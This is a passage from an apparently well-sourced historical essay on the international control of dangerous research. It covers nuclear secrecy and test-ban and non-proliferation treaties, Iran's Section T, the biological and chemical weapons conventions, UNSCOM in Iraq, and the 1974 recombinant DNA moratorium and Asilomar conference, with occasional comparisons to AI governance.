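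The veto clause is the best-known reason the plan failed, but the order of its steps was at least as serious an obstacle. The Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and give up its bomb project while the United States kept a working arsenal, and to trust an Authority in which America's allies would probably hold a majority. The United States would not destroy its bombs in return for a promise that nobody could check. A different voting rule might not have helped. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, an introduction to a collection of Soviet documents, describes Stalin and his foreign minister Molotov as following the talks closely without necessarily thinking an agreement possible or desirable.

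### Information that is secret from birth

While the UN talks went on, the US Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created a category of secret information called restricted data. It covered all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing bomb material, or using that material to generate power. Lawyers call restricted data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, unless the government releases it, whereas ordinary secrets become secret only when an official classifies them. On its face, the rule applies even to a private citizen who has never seen a government document.

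The Act paid for a great deal of nuclear research but punished the disclosure of research results, with penalties up to death for anyone who disclosed them intending to harm the United States. It did not forbid thinking about bombs, so an independent physicist could in theory work out a bomb design at home and then break the law by explaining it to a friend.

The rule's main test came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had pieced together the principle of the hydrogen bomb from published articles, factory visits and interviews. The magazine *The Progressive* planned to print his account, and the government sued under the 1954 version of the Act. It argued that the information was restricted data even if Morland had worked it out himself. In March Judge Robert Warren barred publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation, while wrongly blocking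 it would only curtail the freedom of the press.

The order lasted about six months. During the case a researcher found declassified reports with sensitive weapons data on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos, the government's weapons laboratory. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, describing similar ideas about the bomb, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule violates freedom of speech, and the rule is still law.

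### Treaties against nuclear explosions

The test bans restrict one kind of experiment. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left underground explosions legal because the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how to check for them. The Americans wanted seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviets would accept no more than three. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did little to slow weapons research. About 1,500 of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place underground.

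The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions anywhere. Its organisation in Vienna runs a worldwide network that monitors the ground, oceans and air for shock waves and samples the atmosphere for radioactive particles. The network detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which had a yield of less than a thousand tonnes of TNT, a small fraction of the Hiroshima bomb's.

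Neither treaty forbids weapons research without a nuclear explosion, and the physics of chain reactions allows a lot of it. In an idealised bomb, each fission causes two more. After 80 doublings there are 2^80, or about 10^24, fissions, enough to consume roughly half a kilogram of uranium. If each fission causes only 0.9 more on average, a chain that starts with one fission dies out after about ten, because 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. American scientists have relied on research without nuclear explosions since their last one in 1992. In Nevada they use chemical explosives to compress small amounts of plutonium that cannot sustain a chain reaction. Elsewhere they X-ray imploding metal, fire large lasers at fusion fuel and run simulations on some of the world's fastest computers.

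The simulations depend on data from more than a thousand earlier American explosions. A test ban therefore hinders a newcomer more than an established nuclear power, because the newcomer has no such data to check its programs against. India made a version of this complaint in 1996, when it refused to sign the treaty because it would let the nuclear powers go on improving their weapons in the laboratory. But a test ban would not necessarily stop a newcomer from building a bomb, since the United States dropped its uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the design.

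The 1963 treaty remains in force, but the 1996 treaty has yet to take effect because 44 named states must all ratify it first. After Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, nine of those states had not ratified it, including the United States and China. In October 2025 President Donald Trump ordered American testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said that this would not involve nuclear explosions. In May 2026 diplomats in New York were still discussing the risk that Russia, China and the United States would start testing again, according to an analyst quoted in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

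### Treaties against making nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. Under Article II, states without nuclear weapons promise not to manufacture or otherwise acquire them. Article IV recognises their right to research nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The treaty does not define manufacture. In 1968 the American official William Foster told the Senate that it would include building a prototype bomb, or a component that had no other use, and that the purpose of an activity would matter. Calculating how a bomb works is probably not banned, unless other evidence shows that the government means to build one.

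IAEA inspections track nuclear material. States declare their uranium and plutonium to the agency, whose inspectors measure and seal the material and check the results against the states' records. Routine inspections missed a large secret programme in Iraq, which inspectors working under Security Council Resolution 687 uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to more places. States that accept it must also declare some research on producing nuclear fuel, even if it involves no uranium. The protocol's definition of such research excludes "theoretical or basic scientific research".

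*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) counts only ten states that have ever acquired nuclear weapons, including South Africa, which later gave them up. In the 1960s President Kennedy feared there might be as many as 25 within about a decade. Alliances, cost and American pressure held governments back, as well as the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Vermeer adds that controls usually work better on physical things than on knowledge, and the nuclear treaties fit that pattern. Members may leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

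Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) hold a conference to review it roughly every five years. The May 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. Members last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Goodman attributes the deadlock to Iran in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026). The failure did not change the treaty's obligations, which have no end date. But New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian arsenals, had expired in February without a replacement.

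The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, comes a step closer to banning research. Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief listing what the treaty prohibits, from development, testing and production to the threat of use. The list does not include research, and neither does Resolution 1540. The treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). None of the nine states that have nuclear weapons has joined, so the ban on development binds only states without them.

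### Section T and the ban on computer models

The nuclear rule closest to a ban on AI research applied only to Iran. In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The Security Council's earlier demands on Iran, including the 2006 order to suspend research on enrichment, ended when the agreement took effect on 16 January 2016 (Congressional Research Service, 2018). The agreement let that research continue within limits and, for 15 years, only at the Natanz site.

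Section T dealt with bomb design. *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), lists four kinds of forbidden activity. The first is "designing, developing, acquiring, or using computer models to simulate nuclear explosive devices". The others concern systems that set off explosives at several points at once, high-speed cameras and X-ray machines suited to studying such explosions, and neutron sources driven by explosives. Iran could ask for permission to use the detonation systems and the cameras for non-nuclear purposes, but not the computer models. Section T had no end date, although many limits elsewhere in the agreement ran for 10, 15 or 25 years.

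The drafters had Iran's past work in mind. In 2011 the IAEA had listed 12 areas of that work it wanted to investigate, including "modeling and calculations", according to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix C*. A weapons programme needs such models to work out whether a design will explode, particularly if it cannot risk a test that other countries would detect.

Section T did not specify how anyone would check it. For suspicious activity at undeclared sites, Section Q of the agreement set out a procedure:

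1. The IAEA would explain its concern to Iran and ask for clarification.
2. If the answer did not satisfy it, the agency could request access in writing, and Iran could propose another way to settle the matter.
3. If the two had not agreed within 14 days of that request, a commission of the eight parties had up to seven more days to decide what Iran must do. Five votes were enough, so the Western members could outvote Iran, Russia and China together.
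4. Iran then had three days to comply.

The process could take 24 days from the request for access. Traces of uranium are hard to remove from a building in that time, but a computer file takes seconds to delete.

By 2017 the parties were arguing about whether the IAEA could check compliance with Section T at all. The agency's director, Yukiya Amano, told Reuters that "our tools are limited", because Iran had not promised any declarations or access under that section. VietNamNet's *IAEA chief calls for clarity on disputed section of Iran nuclear deal*, a reprint of the interview, also reports Russia's view that the agency had no authority over the section. Jarrett Blanc, who had worked on carrying out the agreement in the Obama administration, disagreed in *There Is No Crisis in JCPOA Section T* (2017). He pointed out that the agreement as a whole put the IAEA in charge of verification. The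 agency reportedly believed it could do 90 to 95% of the work under the Additional Protocol, which Iran was then applying.

Amano wanted clearer definitions of the forbidden technology. Blanc replied that a precise list could in effect permit any work just below its limits. Without a list, though, inspectors have to argue about purpose case by case. Blanc also noted that nobody had made a credible charge of forbidden activity and that the difficult cases remained hypothetical. His evidence supports the view that the IAEA had legal authority, but it does not show that inspectors would have found a forbidden simulation on an ordinary computer.

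The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), a Washington research group that has long criticised Iran's nuclear programme, described modelling work that it believed Iran had done after 2016 and warned that such work is easy to disguise with cover stories. Engineers use related programs to study mining charges and conventional warheads, so the software alone may be weak evidence of nuclear weapons work.

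The United States left the agreement in 2018. Iran began to exceed the enrichment limits in 2019, and in 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA had relied on for most of its checks under Section T. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That September, Britain, France and Germany used the agreement's procedure to restore the older UN resolutions, including the order against enrichment research, although Iran, Russia and China say the move was invalid.

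Iran and the IAEA signed a new inspection arrangement in Cairo the same month, but Iran declared it void in November, according to an IAEA report that the Iranian outlet Tabnak published as *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). A second war began in February 2026. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* describes the 2015 agreement as defunct and reports that in September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Iran denies seeking a bomb. By mid-November inspectors had returned to only one site, the Bushehr power station, and the IAEA could not say what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

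## Biological and chemical weapons from 1972

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 does not forbid research, and it has no inspectors. The IAEA's methods for tracking nuclear material have no close equivalent for germs, because uranium is scarce and has to be mined, while microbes multiply, and hospitals and vaccine makers need some of the same dangerous ones that an army might use. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 also leaves research lawful, but it backs its ban with declarations and inspections.

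### What the biological ban covers

Under Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention, each member promises never to "develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain" microbes or toxins that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The promise also covers weapons and equipment designed to use them in war. A laboratory may therefore keep a deadly microbe to make a vaccine, but not if its only purpose is to attack someone. Article I lists no organisms, so it also applies to ones that nobody had discovered or made in 1972.

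The exception for protective work appears only in the paragraph on microbes and toxins, so it lets a government grow a germ to test a vaccine but does not cover building a germ bomb. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs. American officials called the project defensive, some arms control experts called it a violation, and no body under the treaty has the authority to decide who is right.

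Britain, which proposed the treaty, originally wanted to restrict research. SIPRI's *The Problem of Chemical and Biological Warfare* (1971) reprints a British working paper of August 1968 that called for a ban on research aimed at forbidden production. Health officials would have had access to any research that might arouse suspicion, and the research would have been open to the public as far as national security and trade secrets allowed. Britain's draft treaty of July 1969 kept the ban on research but did not mention development. That September, the Soviet Union and its allies submitted a rival draft that mentioned development but not research.

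The final treaty uses the Soviet list of verbs. UNODA records that the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts on 5 August 1971, and by then the word "research" had been dropped. *The UK and Why 'Research' Was Dropped from the Draft Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (Walker, 2012) covers the change from the British side.

In 1970, according to SIPRI, Swedish diplomats went through the stages of making a weapon and concluded that a treaty could prohibit development outright but would have to exempt research from both the ban and compulsory checks. An experiment on how a disease spreads can help a vaccine maker and a weapons designer equally, so a ban on research would have depended on the scientist's intent. In *Research and Development in (C)BW*, Leitenberg (1984) examined whether anyone can tell offensive from defensive research, a question he first took up in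 1969 and was still writing about in 2004.

The United States also had a direct interest in the exemption. It kept research and development for defence when it renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and toxins in February 1970, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention*, an overview from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

Defensive research carries its own risk. In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A panel of scientists later found that the laboratory evidence alone could not show whether the FBI was right. If it was, the spores came from research that Article I permits.

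### Why the treaty has no inspectors

In July 1969 the British minister Fred Mulley told the negotiators in Geneva that verification was "simply not possible" for biological weapons. He said a government could secretly make a militarily significant quantity in a building the size of a small house or a large garage. Feakes (2023) quotes the speech in *Verification under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a history of the problem. Feakes heads the small UN office that supports the treaty.

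The Soviet Union objected to foreign inspectors on any terms. It argued that they would have to watch every pharmacy and garage where someone might make such weapons.

The United States argued that the treaty did not need inspectors. It reasoned that a government would not answer a germ attack with germs, because their effects take days to appear and cannot be controlled. The United States could therefore safely give up biological weapons even if it knew that a rival had kept some. This reasoning works only for weapons expected to be of little use. American officials thought chemical weapons were useful in battle, so they insisted on inspections for those and on a separate treaty. Many other governments feared that the chemical treaty would then never come, and it took another 21 years.

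The treaty has no inspections. Instead, Article IV requires each member to prevent violations on its own territory. Members promise to consult one another about problems, and a member that suspects a breach may complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The first British draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged attacks, but the negotiators dropped this provision. Feakes writes that some important states stayed out when the treaty took effect in March 1975, citing its weak provisions.

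The General Assembly had approved the text in December 1971 by 110 votes to none, with one abstention, as the lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov notes. By April 2026 the treaty had 190 members, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a research group in Washington. The treaty has no end date, but a member may leave on three months' notice.

Russia is the only member to have used the complaint procedure. In October 2022 it accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate. Russia and China voted in favour, Britain, France and the United States voted against, and the other ten Council members abstained.

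### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union is the best-documented violator. It was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep its official records. Soon after signing, it greatly expanded its germ weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes that appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Some of the institutes' work was civilian, which made the cover convincing.

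Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole programme employed about 60,000 people at its peak in the late 1980s, roughly half of them in Biopreparat. Other estimates are lower. The count depends on whether it includes people who worked on ordinary medicines or did not know what their research was for. All accounts describe tens of thousands of staff and dozens of sites, as well as the production of weapons agents in quantity, which would have violated the treaty however one defined research.

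The first public sign was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and repeated that explanation when the United States asked about the deaths in 1980, during the treaty's first review conference. In 1992 the American biologist Matthew Meselson led a team that interviewed the victims' families. The team's map, published in 1994, showed that most victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory on a single day.

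The wider programme became known through people who left it. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described a programme far larger than western intelligence had believed. Britain and the United States pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private instead of complaining to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. They did so partly because they did not want to damage his reforms or other arms control talks.

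British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts had cleaned up the sites and often refused to answer questions, but the visitors still saw equipment that made little sense for civilian work. This is some evidence against Mulley's view that inspection could not work, although these inspectors already knew from Pasechnik where to look.

In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and banned it by decree. That September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. The visits stopped in the mid-1990s because the three governments could not agree on access to military laboratories, and Russia has never opened its own. NTI writes that the programme "supposedly" closed in 1992. The US government still accuses Russia of having an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

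The breach lasted most of two decades, and nobody sanctioned the Soviet Union or Russia for it. An accident, defectors and the collapse of the Soviet state did more to expose and end it than any procedure in the treaty.

### The failed protocol and the talks since

Members had begun trying to strengthen the treaty before they knew how large the Soviet programme was. In 1986 they agreed to exchange information each year about their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but many have never sent any. In 1991 they set up an expert group, which examined 21 possible ways to check compliance, from satellite pictures to interviews with staff. The experts concluded that some would help, and in 1995 a new group open to all members began work on a binding protocol.

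By 2001 the draft had 23 articles and about 1,100 pairs of square brackets, which diplomats use to mark wording they have not agreed. In April the chairman offered a compromise text without the brackets. Feakes describes its three main elements. Members would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories every year. Inspectors would visit some at random to check the declarations. If a member suspected a violation, inspectors could investigate a site or an alleged attack. A new organisation in The Hague would have run the system.

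On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the text. The United States argued that the inspections would not catch a determined violator and would expose the secrets of its defence laboratories and drug companies. The group could not even agree on a report of its final session. At the review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the delegates adjourned for a year.

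Other governments' demands were also obstacles to the protocol. China, India, Iran and others wanted it to loosen western controls on exports of biological equipment, which western governments refused. Russia wanted quantity limits, which other delegations thought would legitimise stocks below them. The American rejection spared these governments a decision on whether to accept the protocol, which they might also have found difficult.

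The American objection has some force, because random visits might well have missed a small undeclared laboratory. But a verification system can be worth having even if it detects only large violations. Random visits would have made it harder to hide a programme the size of Biopreparat, because its staff worked at large institutes that the government would have had to declare or explain.

*Compliance & Enforcement in the Biological Weapons Regime* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), sorts the existing rules into binding duties, political commitments and voluntary measures, and calls verification an "elusive" fourth layer. In December 2022, the treaty's review conference created a working group whose agenda again included verification. CBW Events, an online archive of chemical and biological weapons records, lists the group's sessions from 2023 to 2026. Dando and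 Whitby (2025) thought the treaty was unlikely to be strengthened quickly, but that an effective system would probably need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons.

In September 2025 Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, but he gave no details. A year later, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) described the treaty as facing "a defining test". In November 2026 Khotcholava's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* still called for measures to cover the full range of threats, including attacks on agriculture and those that AI makes easier. The treaty still has no inspectorate, and its next review conference is due in 2027.

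### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Chemical weapons raise the same dual-use problem on a larger scale. In 1971 American negotiators calculated that diverting 1% of US output of one common industrial raw material could yield 10,000 tons of nerve agent a year. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997, nevertheless set up an inspectorate, which the biological treaty lacks.

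The 193 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention promise not to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Whether a chemical counts as a weapon depends on its intended purpose, as in the biological treaty. But the convention protects science more than that treaty does, because it lists research among the purposes it does not prohibit.

The drafters then limited that freedom by quantity. The strictest of the treaty's three lists, Schedule 1, covers chemicals that have served as weapons, or easily could, and have little other use. No country may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals for all permitted purposes combined. Russia's declared stock was about 40,000 times that limit. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine without declaring it. Larger amounts require government approval, declarations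 and inspections. A government can therefore test its gas masks, and a chemist can study how a poison works, but neither can lawfully accumulate an arsenal.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has a staff of about 500 to check compliance, while Feakes's office has about four. Members declare their past weapons, their plants and the chemicals that companies make or use above set amounts. Inspectors watched the destruction of declared weapons, and they visit ordinary chemical factories to check that records match production.

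A member that suspects cheating can also demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. Inspectors must get some access to the site within about five days of the formal notice, compared with up to 24 days under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The host may cover equipment or shut down computers to protect secrets. Challenge inspections are the strongest power in the treaty, but no member asked for one in the convention's first 28 years, possibly because governments feared a failed search or retaliation in kind.

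Meselson and Robinson point out that the chemical treaty explicitly requires members to pass criminal laws against violations and to apply them to their own citizens abroad. The biological treaty requires governments to prohibit violations but lets them choose how. Neither treaty requires a government to prosecute a foreigner on its territory for an offence committed elsewhere.

### Destruction and violations

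Eight countries declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia held about 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 28,000, about 94% of the total. The treaty set a deadline of 2007 for destroying them, later extended to 2012, and both countries missed it. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, when the OPCW announced that members had destroyed every declared stockpile. No other treaty has led to the destruction of so large a class of weapons under international supervision.

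Declared stockpiles may not include all of a country's weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. The Security Council ordered Syria to disarm, and it gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later found that Syrian forces had carried out several more chemical attacks, including one at Douma in 2018 that killed 43 people. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, and Russia used its Security Council veto to protect the Syrian government from stronger measures.

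Syria's new government has cooperated since Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. According to the British foreign ministry's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* (FCDO, 2026), Syria has regained its rights in the OPCW, and 42 more munitions left over from Assad's programme were destroyed in August 2026. They had remained in Syria for more than a decade after it was supposed to have disarmed.

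Britain also accuses Russia of using a nerve agent in England in 2018, which led to the death of Dawn Sturgess, and against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020. The FCDO says Russia "highly likely" killed Navalny with a toxin in 2024. It also says Russia regularly uses riot control agents and other toxic chemicals in Ukraine. Russia denies the accusations. OPCW laboratories confirmed the nerve agent in the 2018 and 2020 cases but did not identify who had used it. In 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the OPCW's Executive Council. The amount of nerve agent needed to kill a few people can be far too small for routine factory inspections to detect.

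### Iraq under Resolution 687

The Security Council went beyond both treaties after the Gulf War. Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and its own Kurdish citizens in the 1980s. In Resolution 687 of April 1991, the Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons together with "all research, development, support and manufacturing facilities" for them. It created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to find them and destroy them or make them harmless. Iraq could not freely sell its oil until the Council was satisfied that it had complied.

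The resolution eliminated weapons research sites but did not forbid microbiology or chemistry as subjects. Nuclear work was restricted more tightly for a time. Resolution 707, adopted that August, required Iraq to halt all of it except the use of isotopes in medicine, farming and industry.

UNSCOM had powers that no treaty inspectorate has had. Its staff could go anywhere without notice, interview officials, install cameras and fly over the country. They supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. UNSCOM said its inspections destroyed more of Iraq's banned weapons than the bombing had.

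The biological programme was harder to find. Iraq at first denied having one, then admitted only to a little defensive research. In September 1991 inspectors visited the programme's main production plant, Al Hakam, but found no proof against Iraq's claim that it was a civilian site. Iraq later described it as an animal feed factory. The inspectors made their breakthrough years later, when they found from suppliers' records that Iraq had imported far more material for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. Iraq could not explain where it had gone.

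In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents. The next month Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had supervised the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then admitted that it had also filled bombs and missile warheads with the agents, and handed over a large collection of documents. UNSCOM's inspectors had almost unlimited access, but they took four years to identify Al Hakam, a large plant they had already visited, as a biological weapons site. UNSCOM had the plant demolished in 1996.

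The inspectors also struggled to confirm which weapons Iraq no longer had. Iraq had secretly destroyed many in 1991 without keeping good records, and it could not later prove that it had done so. UNSCOM left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, amid reports that American intelligence had used it to spy on Iraq. Inspectors returned in November 2002 under a successor body, UNMOVIC. They carried out more than 700 inspections and found no evidence of revived programmes, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003.

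An American-led survey team concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed most of its chemical stocks in 1991 and had no militarily significant ones left. Between 2004 and 2011 American troops found about 5,000 old chemical munitions, mostly corroded, made before the Gulf War. The inspectors had missed these remnants but had been right that Iraq had no active arsenal. Governments that wanted certainty did not accept their findings. The Council ended the inspectors' mandate in 2007 and lifted the remaining weapons restrictions in December 2010, almost 20 years after imposing them.

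### Resolution 1540 and private groups

Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, applied to every state, not just a defeated country like Iraq. Investigators had recently exposed a network, run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, that sold nuclear equipment to several governments. An earlier warning came in 1995, when the Japanese religious group Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo underground. The group had built its own laboratories and recruited trained scientists.

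Governments had to outlaw weapons work by such groups, guard dangerous materials and control their export. The resolution gave states outside the weapons treaties some of the same duties as treaty members. Pakistan and several other countries questioned whether the Council's 15 members should legislate for the rest of the world, but the Council adopted the resolution unanimously.

States report to a committee, which compares their laws with the resolution's requirements and arranges help for those that ask for it. The committee has no inspectors, and the resolution sets no penalty for a government that does nothing. More than 180 states have sent at least one report. The reports show which laws exist, but not how often police enforce them or whether the laws have stopped an attack. The Council has extended the committee's mandate to November 2032, but the duty to legislate has no end date.

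## The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974

In July 1974, eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain genetic engineering experiments. The pause had no legal force but held for seven months without a known violation. Commentators often compare it with later appeals, including the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training.

### Joining DNA from different species

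By the early 1970s biologists had enzymes that cut DNA at particular short sequences. Some leave ends that stick to any piece of DNA cut the same way. A researcher could cut out a frog gene, join it to a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own) and put the ring into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. A bacterium that divides every half hour has about 17 million descendants after 12 hours, and nearly all of them may carry the gene. Biologists could now make enough copies of a single animal gene to study it, and they hoped that bacteria would one day make human proteins such as insulin.

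Scientists worried mainly because the experiments used *E. coli*, which lives in the human intestine and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. An engineered strain that escaped from a laboratory might spread resistance to antibiotics or carry genes from a cancer virus into people's bodies.

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned an experiment of the second kind. He wanted to combine DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, with DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a course in June 1971, and one of her instructors, Robert Pollack, called Berg to object. Berg was indignant, but he consulted other scientists and decided not to put the hybrid into *E. coli*. His group joined the DNA in a test tube in 1972.

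The following year Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) found a much simpler method. Berg said it "made it possible for anybody to do anything", according to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the affair in the magazine Distillations. Scientists telephoned him to ask for materials, and he found that some had not considered the risks of what they planned to do.

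### The letter of July 1974

Boyer described the new method at a conference in New Hampshire in June 1973, and most of those present voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's two chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote to the Academy's president that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public. They asked for a committee that could recommend "specific actions or guidelines", but did not ask anyone to stop work. The Academy put Berg in charge of the committee, which met in April 1974.

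Its members published their appeal that July as a letter. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

1. making plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to produce toxins, where those strains did not already have it, or that combined resistance to several useful antibiotics in a way unknown in nature;
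2. joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

"Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules" asked scientists only to weigh carefully any plans for a third type of experiment, putting animal genes into bacteria, because animal cells often contain sequences resembling those of tumour viruses. Biologists could still join DNA from two harmless bacteria during the moratorium, although popular accounts sometimes describe it as a halt to all genetic engineering.

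The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile experiments. They proposed no inspections or penalties. The pause was to last until someone had evaluated the hazards better or found adequate ways to stop the molecules spreading. They called for an international meeting early in 1975 and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to set up a committee to write guidelines.

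### The Asilomar meeting

About 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, in the last week of February 1975. About 60 came from outside the United States. Most of the 150 were molecular biologists, but a few were lawyers and 16 were reporters. The reporters agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

The scientists disagreed about almost everything. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but now wanted the moratorium lifted with or without guidelines. On the last evening, lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable if an experiment injured someone, which made the participants take the decision more seriously. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and nearly everyone accepted it in the morning. Watson, Cohen and another Nobel laureate, Joshua Lederberg, voted against it, according to *The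 Asilomar Conference*, Grace's 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) lets most work resume under the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
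| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection |
| Low | Cloning DNA from frogs and other cold-blooded animals | No pipetting by mouth; restricted access; safety cabinets for work that makes a spray |
| Moderate | Cloning DNA from mammals, birds or animal viruses | Gloves; air pressure kept low so that air flows inward; weakened bacteria |
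| High | Making organisms that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks; showers on leaving; treatment of waste air and water; rigorously tested weakened bacteria |
| Too high for now | Cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes, or toxin genes; growing more than 10 litres of a culture that makes a harmful product | Experiment deferred |

The ranking of animals depended on a guess that DNA from warm-blooded species was more likely to contain hidden viruses that could infect people. This DNA therefore needed stronger precautions until someone had fully characterised the cloned piece.

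The more original idea was biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory and plasmids that could not easily move to other bacteria. The participants thought this could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". But the strains did not exist yet, and NIH approved the first suitable one only in late 1976. No one had measured the hazards either. Under the 1974 letter, the pause was to last until the hazards were better understood or there were adequate safeguards. The meeting ended it with a plan for achieving both.

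### The NIH guidelines

NIH's new advisory committee adopted the Asilomar rules as a stopgap within a day of the meeting and took 16 months to replace them. The final guidelines, which the National Institutes of Health (1976) released on 23 June, were stricter. NIH kept a list of forbidden experiments and added to it the deliberate release of engineered organisms into the environment.

NIH graded laboratories from P1 to P4 and weakened strains from EK1 to EK3, and allowed scientists to make up for less of one kind of protection with more of the other. Cloning most monkey or human DNA, for example, required either a P4 laboratory with EK2 bacteria or a P3 laboratory with the safer EK3 bacteria. For EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, so a spill of that size would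 leave around ten survivors. Ten litres would leave about 100,000, which helps to explain why the rules were so much stricter for large volumes.

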